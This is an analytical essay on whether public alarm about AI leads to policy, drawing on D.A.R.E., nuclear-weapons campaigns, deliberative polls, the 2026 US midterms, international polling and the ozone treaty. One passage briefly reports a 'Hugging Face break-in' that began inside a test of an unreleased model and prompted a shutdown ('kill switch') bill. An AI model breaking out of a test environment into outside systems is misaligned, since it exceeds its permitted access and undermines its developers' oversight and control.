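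Drug Abuse Resistance Education (D.A.R.E.) shows how badly a popular programme can do. The Los Angeles police and school district started it in 1983. Uniformed officers visited classrooms, typically once a week for 17 weeks, to teach children about drugs and how to refuse them. Parents, police and politicians loved it, and it spread to about three-quarters of American school districts.

Susan Ennett and colleagues combined eight evaluations of D.A.R.E. in 1994. They reported effects on the same *d* scale as the climate and fear studies:

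| What D.A.R.E. changed | *d* |
|---|---|
| Knowledge about drugs | 0.42 |
| Attitudes to drugs | 0.11 |
| Drug use | 0.06 |

Children in the D.A.R.E. program learned the material, but it had little effect on their attitudes to drugs and almost none on their behavior. Donald Lynam and colleagues followed up about 1,000 people at age 20, ten years after sixth grade, and found no lasting benefit. D.A.R.E. replaced its curriculum in 2009.

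The comparison with AI isn't exact, because refusing a cigarette from a friend is harder than telling a pollster that AI worries you. But the experiments on climate consensus found a similar gap between what people learned and what they believed. D.A.R.E. also kept its funding for years after the evaluations came out, because adults judged it by how many schools used it. An AI safety curriculum could easily be judged the same way, with organisers reporting the number of classrooms to donors and nobody checking what the pupils believe a year later.

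### The time a curriculum takes

England began a review of its national curriculum in July 2024, and schools are due to start teaching the new version in September 2028. A child who starts secondary school that month will turn 18 in 2034 or 2035. China's education ministry set a target of making AI lessons more or less universal by 2030. The OECD plans to test 15-year-olds on media and AI literacy in 2029, so governments won't know how well such lessons work until after that.

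The value of a curriculum depends on how much time there is, and AI forecasts vary widely. In the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, researchers collectively gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The English child would be 30 by then and could have voted in several elections. Jacob Coxon's warning concerned the end of the decade, when the child would be 13 or 14. Dario Amodei's warning, made the same month, concerned the next six to 12 months.

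Anyone who believes the shorter forecasts has little reason to spend money on curriculum reform. The North Carolina study offers a partial way around the delay. Its lessons reached voters through their children within a school year, and individual teachers can add a few lessons without waiting for a ministry. If the longer forecasts are right, schools are one of the better investments, because a twenty-year campaign will need new supporters and the effects of adverts fade in a week. There is also a separate case for AI lessons, since children will use the technology anyway and should know when it is wrong.

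### Asking people to hear both sides

Deliberation differs from teaching because nobody decides the right answer in advance. In a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, organisers recruit a representative sample and survey their opinions. Participants read a briefing that both supporters and opponents have checked, discuss it in small groups with a moderator, and question experts on each side. They then retake the survey. Citizens' assemblies are usually smaller and longer, and end with recommendations.

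People's opinions can change a lot. In September 2019 Fishkin and colleagues brought 523 American voters to Dallas for America in One Room, a long weekend of discussion, and surveyed a comparison group who stayed at home. The share of Republicans who wanted to force undocumented immigrants to leave the country fell from 79% to 40%. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn child a government savings bond fell from 62% to 21%. The parties ended up closer together on many of the most divisive questions, so deliberation looks more effective than a balanced leaflet. Kahan's participants read alone, whereas these voters had to explain their views to someone from the other party.

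In October 2023 Meta, working with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, ran one deliberative poll on AI with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. They met online in small groups over a weekend to discuss how chatbots should behave. More of them thought AI had a positive impact at the end than at the start. Majorities also accepted chatbots that remember past conversations or act like people, provided users know about it.

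Two weeks of discussion made Britons warier of GM crops, while a weekend of discussion made people in four countries more comfortable with AI. The subject may explain the difference, because Meta's participants discussed how chatbots should behave, not whether anyone should build superintelligence. Meta also paid for the event and chose the questions, and even with a scrupulous briefing, a company that sells chatbots is unlikely to ask people whether it should stop.

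A deliberative poll on superintelligence would need a sponsor with no stake in the answer and a briefing that both Nate Soares and Arvind Narayanan would accept as fair. It would change only the participants' minds, and everyone else would hear about it as one more poll. But it would show how opinion changes when people have had time to hear the objections, which none of the message tests do. Campaigners who commissioned one would have to be willing to publish the result even if the participants became less worried.

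## Whether public alarm becomes policy

If people still wanted strong precautions against AI after hearing both sides, they would need a government willing to act on their wishes. Three American campaigns against nuclear weapons won much more public support than AI campaigners have so far, and historians have had decades to study how that support affected policy.

### The atomic scientists

The scientists who had built the atomic bomb began to organise within weeks of its use on Hiroshima in August 1945. That October, Congress took up the May–Johnson bill, which would have put atomic research under a part-time commission open to serving military officers and imposed long prison sentences for breaches of secrecy. Scientists from Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos travelled to Washington to stop it. They taught senators nuclear physics over dinner and formed what became the Federation of American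 Scientists.

They also took their case to the public, arguing that other countries would soon have the bomb, that no defence would work against it, and that only international control could keep people safe. *One World or None*, a one-dollar paperback they brought out in March 1946, had contributions from Albert Einstein, Niels Bohr and Robert Oppenheimer and sold about 100,000 copies. The physicist Philip Morrison, who had walked through the ruins of Hiroshima, used his chapter to describe the same bomb exploding over Manhattan. The chemist Harold Urey had already told readers of *Collier's* magazine that he was writing to frighten them, because he was frightened himself. In May, Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard set up the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists to raise money for this work. Einstein wanted the facts to reach ordinary Americans and expected the country's position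 to come from them.

The scientists won on the domestic question. Senator Brien McMahon proposed a full-time civilian commission in place of the May–Johnson scheme. When Senator Arthur Vandenberg tried to give the military a say over everything the commission did, the scientists and their allies in churches, unions and women's groups got tens of thousands of people to write to the Senate. Vandenberg accepted a weaker role for the military, and President Truman signed McMahon's bill in August 1946.

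The scientists had advantages that AI campaigners lack. Congress was going to pass a law anyway, because someone had to run the government's bomb factories after the war, so the scientists only had to change it. The government owned the industry, so few companies had profits to defend. The law also didn't need the agreement of other countries.

International control of atomic energy needed the Soviet Union's agreement. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy production, starting with uranium mining, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs, but only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted America to destroy them first. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the Baruch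 Plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council.

Frightened Americans could not influence Stalin, who was already building a bomb. They also paid less attention to arms control than to the weapons themselves. In *The Politics of Failure*, a study of American opinion based on more than 500 polls, Graham (1989) found that awareness, knowledge and interest were about twice as high for nuclear weapons as for negotiations to limit them.

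The historian Paul Boyer argues in *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985) that the scientists' campaign ended up building support for a larger nuclear arsenal. It had taught Americans that the bomb was terrifying, that an enemy would get it and that there was no defense against it. Those beliefs were reasons to support international control while it seemed possible, but after the Soviets refused it, they became reasons to have more and bigger bombs than the enemy. Urey himself said unhappily in January 1950 that the United States should build the hydrogen bomb. The civilian commission that the scientists had fought for made the weapons, and the American stockpile grew from about ten bombs in 1946 to about 300 in 1950.

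It is hard to tell how much the campaign contributed to this, because the Berlin blockade and the first Soviet atomic test would have frightened Americans even without *One World or None*. But Urey's case shows that people can keep the fear a campaign gave them and still abandon the policy it proposed.

### Fallout and the test ban

The next wave of nuclear fear did end in a treaty. Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* (1984) begins with the decade before the Partial Test Ban Treaty, when hydrogen bomb tests spread radioactive dust around the world. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955, and strontium-90 turned up in wheat and milk in 1959. The Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy ran an advertisement showing Benjamin Spock, the country's best-known baby doctor, frowning at a little girl above the words "Dr. Spock Is Worried".

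In 1959, 64% of Americans called war, "especially nuclear war", the nation's most urgent problem. By comparison, only 1% named technology of any kind when Gallup asked in September 2026. The 1959 result shows that the public can rank a danger to the whole species above all other problems. It probably helped that fallout from nuclear tests was contaminating the milk parents gave their children.

The 1963 treaty ended Soviet and American tests in the open air. By 1965 the 64% had fallen to 16%, and the issue soon vanished from the list. The Student Peace Union, which had drawn hundreds of delegates to its conventions, disbanded in 1964 after only 25 turned up. The treaty had dealt with the fallout in people's food, but the arms race continued, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty, underground, than it had before it. A campaign against superintelligence that won a modest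 law could lose public support in the same way.

### The Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign

By 1979 several American peace groups were asking the United States to stop making nuclear weapons, whether or not the Soviet Union did. Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, told them that most Americans would agree with them if they asked the Soviet Union to stop too. Her four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", published in April 1980, proposed in plain language that both superpowers freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons.

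Forsberg and a fellow activist, George Sommaripa, planned the campaign in four stages, to run until 1984. It would win over the peace organisations, then major interest groups, then Middle America through public education, and only then enter electoral politics. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, keen supporters departed from this plan within months by putting a freeze on the ballot in western Massachusetts. The measure won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted. The organisers then put their headquarters in St. Louis, far from the usual centres of protest, to look as mainstream as possible.

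The nuclear freeze campaign grew fast. On 12 June 1982 nearly a million people marched in New York, the largest political rally the country had seen. That autumn about a third of the American electorate could vote on a freeze, and it won in nine of ten states. Across five polls in 1983, an average of 72% supported it and 20% opposed it. The Catholic bishops, the main Protestant churches and the AFL-CIO union federation all backed it.

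Some of this support was thin. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* cites a *Newsweek* poll from March 1982 in which 60% favoured a freeze, although 43% had not heard of the campaign for one. In California the campaign spent about $2 million on advertisements and won by only 52% to 48%. One activist later complained that the money had done nothing to build a local network that could produce a hundred letters at short notice.

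Politicians found it easy to support a nuclear freeze in a form that committed them to little. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution that left the United States and the Soviet Union to decide "when and how" to freeze. The following week Congress authorised money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. The Senate rejected the freeze resolution in November. In 1984 the Democrats put a freeze in their platform, but their candidate, Walter Mondale, didn't make arms control a defining issue, and Ronald Reagan won 49 states.

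Forsberg's decision to ask both sides to stop brought in people who would never have accepted American disarmament alone. But it also allowed any politician to endorse a freeze and still vote for new missiles until Moscow signed.

### How the White House answered

Reagan's staff took the nuclear freeze campaign seriously. Robert McFarlane, then deputy national security adviser, chaired a group from the CIA, the Pentagon, the State Department and other agencies, and told its members to speak against the freeze around the country. The staff disagreed about tactics. James Cicconi, an aide to the chief of staff, argued that the administration would not "succeed in co-opting any significant part" of the movement unless it adopted the movement's language. Red Cavaney, another aide, advised against mocking people who held their beliefs on moral grounds.

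*Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?* (Peterson, 2011) describes a muddled year in which the Reagan administration tried several approaches at once. Officials hoped to use abortion to separate Catholics from the secular activists who ran the nuclear freeze campaign. Cavaney assumed that nearly all evangelical Christians would side with the president, but they favoured a freeze by three to one, as did the public overall. Reagan said that foreign agents had helped start the movement, but the FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union controlled it. None of these efforts prevented the referendum results, and Republicans lost 26 seats in the House that November.

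Reagan answered the Freeze successfully in March 1983, when he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop a shield against incoming missiles. He asked whether it would not be better to save lives than to avenge them. The Freeze had argued that living under the threat of mutual destruction was intolerable. Reagan agreed, and offered a solution that didn't require anyone to trust the Soviet Union or cancel a weapon. Voters who were afraid of nuclear war could support him because of that fear.

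Some of Reagan's allies had planned for the missile shield to undercut the freeze movement. The physicist Edward Teller had written to Reagan in July 1982 that such technology would be "a uniquely effective reply" to the movement, and a writer at the Heritage Foundation boasted of a secret weapon that would turn it inside out. Reagan's own motives were probably more mixed, since he disliked nuclear weapons and wanted the shield to work, but a leader doesn't have to be cynical for his policy to co-opt a movement.

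The Strategic Defense Initiative weakened the nuclear freeze movement by giving people another way to act on the same fear. It didn't change their minds about a freeze, since polls showed virtually the same support in 1983 as in 1982. Press coverage of the movement fell away soon afterwards, and a campaign that judged its strength by polling would have missed the decline.

### What changed Reagan's policy

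Wittner thinks public pressure brought Reagan to sign the 1987 missile treaty. Peterson thinks this gives the antinuclear movement too much credit, because the movement had lost its force before the 1984 election. Other historians, including Paul Lettow, credit Reagan's own long-standing wish to abolish nuclear weapons, and others credit Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in Moscow in March 1985.

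| Date | What Reagan's government did | State of the protests |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Offered to cancel new missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own | Large in Europe, growing in America |
| April 1982 | Reagan began to say that a nuclear war "cannot be won" | Freeze resolution newly before Congress |
| November 1983 | Began deploying the missiles in Europe | Freeze support at about 72% |
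| January 1984 | Reagan gave a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union | Press coverage falling |
| December 1987 | Signed the treaty with Gorbachev | Freeze campaign had merged into another group |

Reagan began to talk differently about nuclear weapons while the protests were at their height and before Gorbachev took power, so Gorbachev can't explain the new tone. But Reagan's weapons policy hardly changed until the movement had faded and he had no more elections to win, which is a difficulty for Wittner's argument. Reagan's convictions don't explain the timing well either. In 1945 he belonged to a group that wanted to abolish atomic weapons, yet he went on to oppose every arms control agreement his predecessors negotiated.

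One of Reagan's private remarks is more revealing than the speeches. In the autumn of 1983 he told his secretary of state, George Shultz, that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should go to the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Political concerns prompted the remark, as Wittner would expect, but the proposal went far beyond a freeze and horrified Shultz, so the idea seems to have been Reagan's own. The evidence on Gorbachev is weaker. He said in 1988 that his thinking had absorbed the demands of antiwar movements, but he was talking to *The Washington Post*, whose readers he had good reason to flatter.

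The protesters can fairly claim credit for the wording of the 1981 offer, known as the "zero option". Wittner's *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement* quotes officials who recalled that its designers expected the Soviet Union to refuse, which would let the missiles go ahead. Richard Burt of the State Department told the activist Mary Kaldor that the administration had got the idea from her movement's banners. Reagan's officials had adopted the protesters' demand as propaganda, but Gorbachev accepted it six years later and it became the basis of a treaty.

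So the movement probably changed Reagan's language and the terms on offer, which was a real achievement. But the treaty wasn't possible until a third change of Soviet leader brought Gorbachev to power, and no campaign could have planned that luck. AI campaigners who expect to win within a year or two don't have time to wait for a similar change.

### When majorities get their way

Graham's study suggests that the Freeze should have done better. He compared polls with government decisions on four arms control efforts between 1945 and 1980, and worked out how much public support it took to influence those decisions. The right-hand column of the table shows 2026 American polls on AI on the same scale.

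| Share in favour | Effect on decisions, according to Graham | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50% | Rarely any | Pausing development (48%) |
| 50–59% | A popular president can defy it, at some risk | A slowdown is a good thing (55%) |
| 60–69% | Influences policy even against powerful officials | No superintelligence until proven safe (69%) |
| 70–79% | Makes the government act and deters opponents | Safe development over staying ahead (73%) |
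| 80% or more | Sweeps opposition away | Independent safety standards (86%) |

On this scale, a freeze, with 72% support, should have become policy, and AI companies should soon face compulsory safety standards. One reason to doubt the second prediction is that Graham's cases were all negotiations that an American government chose to begin, so the public was helping or hindering a president who already wanted some kind of agreement. The Freeze campaign asked a president for something he opposed, as AI campaigners are doing now. Graham also found that the effect of public opinion depended on how well rival activists understood the public and addressed it in familiar terms, and Reagan was very good at both.

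In broader research, policy has followed public opinion less reliably. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro examined 357 shifts in American opinion between 1935 and 1979. When policy changed afterwards, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time, and more often when the shift in opinion was large. Martin Gilens and Page later studied 1,779 proposed policies from 1981 to 2002. Even when 80% of the public wanted a change, the government made it within four years only about 43% of the time. They concluded that ordinary citizens had almost no independent influence after accounting for the preferences of the rich and organised interests. Critics replied that the rich and the middle class agree on most questions, which makes it hard to separate their influence.

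Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared public opinion and law on 39 policies across the American states. The law matched the majority's view only about half the time, and more often on issues that got a lot of attention. All this work suggests that there is a bias in favour of existing law, and that public attention is one of the things that can overcome it.

### Congress and the states after September 2026

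Jacob Coxon's resignation alarmed the country eight weeks before the midterm elections. On 16 September, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the chance to act before the vote had essentially gone. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) gave President Trump's opposition as one reason agreement was so hard to reach.

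The boldest proposal was not a response to the resignation. On 3 September, five days before Coxon's posts, Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence, though its text was not yet public, according to NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026). Sanders and Greg Casar unveiled the full bill on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass.

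The bill may also ban more than its title suggests. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a summary that defines superintelligence as AI that can match people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. On the day Sanders announced the ban, OpenAI released Astra, and its president said the model might already count as artificial general intelligence, which usually means roughly human-level ability. Voters who support banning a future system might change their minds if the ban covered one they already use.

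The Hugging Face break-in had prompted a narrower bill. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident in July. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it covers systems that companies offer to others, and incidents outside structured testing. The break-in began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have covered the incident that led to it. In late November it was still in committee.

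Ten House members from both parties asked their leaders in September to speed up bills like this one, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Trump preferred the voluntary accord he signed with the companies that month.

Governors could move faster. In California, Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed up a law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, and Wes Moore of Maryland announced his own plan. Both may run for president in 2028, so they may have been thinking about voters outside their states. Congress could still undo some of this. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on advanced AI, would stop states from adding new audit and incident-reporting requirements. One of its sponsors has since proposed keeping stricter state laws.

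### The midterms

On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes winners from Texas to Pennsylvania who had run against data centres and technology billionaires. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

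Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, asked voters what had driven their choice. AI came last, at 1%, he told a panel covered in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). Voters were concerned about AI, but few said it had driven their vote, a familiar pattern that makes it hard to believe AI decided the election. Democrats made gains across the country when voters were thinking mainly about the economy and the state of democracy, and many of the candidates who attacked technology companies would presumably have won anyway.

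The AI industry's money doesn't determine whether public alarm becomes policy either. Public First, which wants stricter rules and gets some of its money from Anthropic, spent more than $63 million, and ten of its 17 candidates won. Leading the Future, which wants lighter rules, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. But many of those 41 held safe seats, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The two groups' most expensive fight was a New York primary in June. Public First spent $15 million on Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent $8 million on the other side, and Bores lost. After OpenAI staff protested over that race, the company's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future.

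Helping a candidate win doesn't guarantee their support on policy. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed the kind of state regulation its donors oppose.

The clearest results came from local ballots, where opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 contests. Republican areas voted much like Democratic ones. People complained about electricity bills and water, and some told Buchanan in focus groups that the buildings were "soulless" places where "nobody actually works". A few politicians have tried to connect this anger to the larger dangers of AI. William Lawrence won a House seat in Michigan on a campaign against local data centres and also called for a pause in AI development.

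Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect households from the cost of powering data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters had been asking for that protection all year, but the bill wouldn't make any AI system safer.

### How much low salience explains

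Low salience explains much of this. If 1% of voters choose a candidate because of AI, a senator who ignores the 86% who want safety standards has little to fear. Graham found that leaders usually mistake the views of politically active people for those of the public, so a small, vocal group can have more influence than 1% of voters would suggest. But the industry's lobbyists are also active, and there are many more of them.

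Low salience doesn't fully explain these defeats. The opponents of data centres won despite it, because their question was on the ballot by itself and voters didn't have to weigh it against the price of groceries. The nuclear freeze campaign did well in referendums for the same reason, but lost once people had to choose between Reagan and Mondale. A million people had marched for it, far more than AI safety has ever mobilised.

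It also matters who needs the law to change. Neighbours can stop a data centre by blocking the permission it usually needs, but opponents of training a more powerful model have to pass a new law, because companies don't need permission to train one. In 2025 the industry wanted a new law to stop states from regulating AI, and the Senate rejected it with 99 votes, even though AI was no more salient to voters then.

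Passing a law will be hard even for the new majority. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so even if all 56 Democrats voted together, they would need four Republicans. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. The Democrats also disagree among themselves. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against a special committee on AI because it would take work away from their own committees.

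The new Congress will provide a better test than September did. If Democrats can't pass compulsory safety standards through the House, where they have a comfortable majority and the public agrees with them, the reason can't be Trump and is probably lobbying or the low priority voters give the issue. If Trump vetoes a bill, campaigners will need Republican voters who care enough about AI to frighten Republican senators. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that AI is changing faster than Congress usually legislates, a difficulty the Freeze never had. A freeze on warheads would have meant much the same thing in 1984 as in 1980, but a safety standard written for today's models could be out of date before the Senate votes on it.

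## Whether agreement can cross borders

A strict American law would leave companies in China and elsewhere free to build what it forbids. Campaigners who want a worldwide halt need other governments to join, and many hope that alarmed voters abroad will help persuade them. So far the alarm is strongest in rich Western countries.

### Opinion in rich and poor countries

Politico's September poll on extinction also covered Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. Public First questioned more than 2,000 people in each country in the week after Jacob Coxon's resignation. Depending on the country, between 45.1% and 50.8% wanted to pause the development of more powerful systems, and between 30.6% and 39.8% wanted to carry on, according to the Ukrainian-language news site IRTAFAX. To Pontiki's *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026) reports that support for a pause was highest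 in Britain and lowest in Germany. More than half the people in every country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

In Canada and Britain, 53% of respondents were willing to see their country fall behind in AI if that kept people safe, according to Magyar Nemzet's *Itt a felmérés* (2026). That is fairly easy to accept in countries that aren't in the lead. Among Americans who had voted for Donald Trump, nearly half said the United States should stay ahead even if it had to take risks.

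Opinion in poorer countries looks quite different. Zhang and Johnson, in *AI becomes a top global concern*, describe a larger Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. When the firm asked whether AI would make society better or worse, Americans and Canadians were the most negative on balance. Nigerians were the most positive, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil.

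Gallup found a similar divide across 37 countries (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). On average, 72% of respondents felt curious, happy or excited about AI, and 41% felt worried, sad or angry (Cave, *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds*). Negative feelings outweighed positive ones only in the United States, Egypt and the Palestinian territories. Pablo Diego-Rosell, the Gallup scientist in charge, told Gault that this worry "appears to be a uniquely Western phenomenon", though he had not yet seen results for France or Germany (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

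Part of the optimism comes from how Gallup asked the question. People could report several feelings, and curiosity counted as positive, although people can be curious about something that frightens them. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people whether they were more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Its *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) reports that 13% were more excited in the typical middle-income country and 14% in the typical rich one. In middle-income countries 31% were more concerned, compared with 40% in rich ones.

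Many people outside rich countries don't know much about AI. In the typical middle-income country, 28% told Pew they had heard nothing at all about it, compared with 9% in rich countries. Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, warn that a question that makes sense in one country may confuse people in another. Online surveys in poorer countries also mostly reach people with good internet access. That may be why Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* places Egypt among the countries most favourable to AI, whereas Gallup found more negative than positive feelings there.

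Opinion can also change fast. Pew Research Center's *What do young people around the world think about AI?* (2026) found that the share of Swedish adults under 35 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 24% in 2025 to 45% a year later. It also found rising concern among young adults in Poland, Brazil, Japan and Australia. Campaigners could reasonably expect other countries to follow as AI reaches them, although using AI doesn't necessarily make a country anxious. Singapore, Israel and China have a higher share of daily users than the United States and are far more hopeful.

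Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American group that favours new technology, draws the opposite lesson. He told Politico that people fear AI before they have much experience of it, since about a third of the people in its poll had never or hardly ever used AI. Gallup's American figures only partly support him. Daily users were the least likely to be worried (68%), but occasional users were more likely to be worried (80%) than people who had never tried AI (74%).

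### What people in many countries agree on

The belief that AI will destroy jobs is the one most widely shared across countries. In 34 of 37 countries, more people expected AI to lead to fewer jobs than to more jobs, according to Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026). Support for regulation is also widespread. In spring 2024, long before the latest alarm, majorities in all 11 countries studied by Sacchi and Buzzelli (2026), in *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety*, wanted an independent authority to oversee generative AI, ranging from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in Britain.

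These results support the case for starting campaigns with harms people already feel. However, a government can protect workers or set up a regulator without consulting other countries, so agreement on jobs creates little demand for a treaty.

American voters are almost evenly divided on whether to coordinate AI rules with other countries. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, 51% favored coordination and 49% wanted the United States to act independently. About six in ten Democrats chose coordination, and about six in ten Republicans chose independence. A treaty needs 67 votes in the Senate, so Republican voters' preference for independence matters more than the national split.

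### Opinion in China

In a Gallup survey, 93% of Chinese adults who had heard of AI said it would help people in their country and improve their own lives, according to Crónica's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026). That was the highest figure of any country surveyed. Melbourne Business School lists China among six emerging economies where people especially trust AI, and says people in emerging economies are more likely to think existing safeguards are adequate.

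Some Chinese respondents may have given the answer they thought was safe. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg tested for this kind of caution in a 2019 study of support for the Chinese government. They gave people lists of statements and asked only how many they agreed with, so nobody had to reveal their view of any particular statement. Support was up to 25 percentage points lower than when researchers asked directly. AI is a less sensitive topic than the Communist Party, but it has been an official national priority since 2017. However, Nigerians and Israelis are also hopeful about AI, and fear of the authorities can't explain their answers.

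People who are hopeful about AI can still want safeguards. In April 2023 the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, a Beijing research group led by the scientist Yi Zeng, asked 566 people in China about the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. About 27% supported the pause, while about 91% wanted ethics and safety rules for large models used in services to the public. The survey is now old, and its sample was small and probably not representative. But the gap resembles the one in American polls, where far more people support safety standards than support stopping.

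### Campaigning where the state controls the media

ControlAI tries to alarm voters and get them to write to their representatives. Chinese censors are especially likely to delete that kind of appeal. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media sites before censors could remove them, then checked which ones disappeared. They reported that censors often left up harsh criticism of officials but tended to remove posts that might bring people together to act. So a Chinese scientist may be able to warn about superintelligence online, but probably can't organise a mass petition about it there.

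Outreach in China can reach a very large audience and then be cut off suddenly. In February 2015 the journalist Chai Jing released *Under the Dome*, a self-funded documentary about air pollution. People watched it well over 100 million times within days, and the new environment minister compared it to *Silent Spring*, the 1962 book that helped start the American environmental movement. About a week after its release, the authorities had it removed from Chinese websites. The government had declared "war" on pollution the year before, so officials objected to an audience they didn't control rather than to the film's subject.

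Foreign groups face more obstacles. Since 2017 they have had to find an official Chinese sponsor and register with the police before working in the country. Their main remaining option is persuasion among experts, such as the meetings where Andrew Yao and other Chinese scientists agreed on red lines with Western colleagues. Translated books and technical papers also reach Chinese researchers, some of whom advise the government.

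A mass campaign would therefore put pressure mostly on democratic governments. But Chinese leaders can restrict an industry without waiting for public opinion. In 2021 they limited under-18s to about three hours of online gaming a week, with no election or mass campaign. If they became convinced superintelligence threatened their own power, they could probably act faster than Congress.

### How the world agreed to protect the ozone layer

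The ozone treaty is the success that campaigners most want to repeat. It began with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that companies used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam because they were cheap and didn't burn or poison people. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone, the gas that shields life on the ground from most of that light:

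Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Other scientists could test the theory's predictions with balloons and laboratory experiments, even though nobody had yet seen any damage.

American consumers cut their use of aerosol sprays by more than half before their government acted, according to Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). The change was easy because a roll-on deodorant or a pump spray did the same job. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs, and in 1978 the United States banned them in most sprays.

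Then progress slowed. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators and air conditioning, and sales for those uses kept growing. Scientists' estimates of the eventual ozone loss also fell, from about 16% in 1979 to 2–4% in 1984. European governments, whose voters had paid much less attention, protected their own producers. In March 1985 countries signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to cooperate on research but did not require any cuts.

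Two months later, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. The "ozone hole" frightened the public and raised the pressure on governments. But Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the hole played little part in the bargaining, because scientists hadn't yet proved that CFCs had caused it.

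In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Scientists proved soon afterwards that CFCs were causing the ozone hole, and governments tightened the limits to a near-complete ban. Every member of the United Nations has now joined the treaty.

### Why companies and reluctant countries went along

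DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, fought regulation for more than a decade before calling for international limits in 1986. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it was better placed than most rivals to develop replacements, which it could sell at a higher price once CFCs were illegal. Environmentalists had also sued the American government in 1984 to force a law that would bind DuPont but not its European competitors, whereas a treaty would treat all producers alike.

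The American government also had an unusually easy decision. Sunstein cites an official estimate that the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it more than $3.5 trillion in benefits, mostly from preventing skin cancer deaths. The estimated benefits to Americans would have been over $1.3 trillion even if no other country had acted. The precise figures are debatable, but they could be wrong by a factor of ten and still support the same decision.

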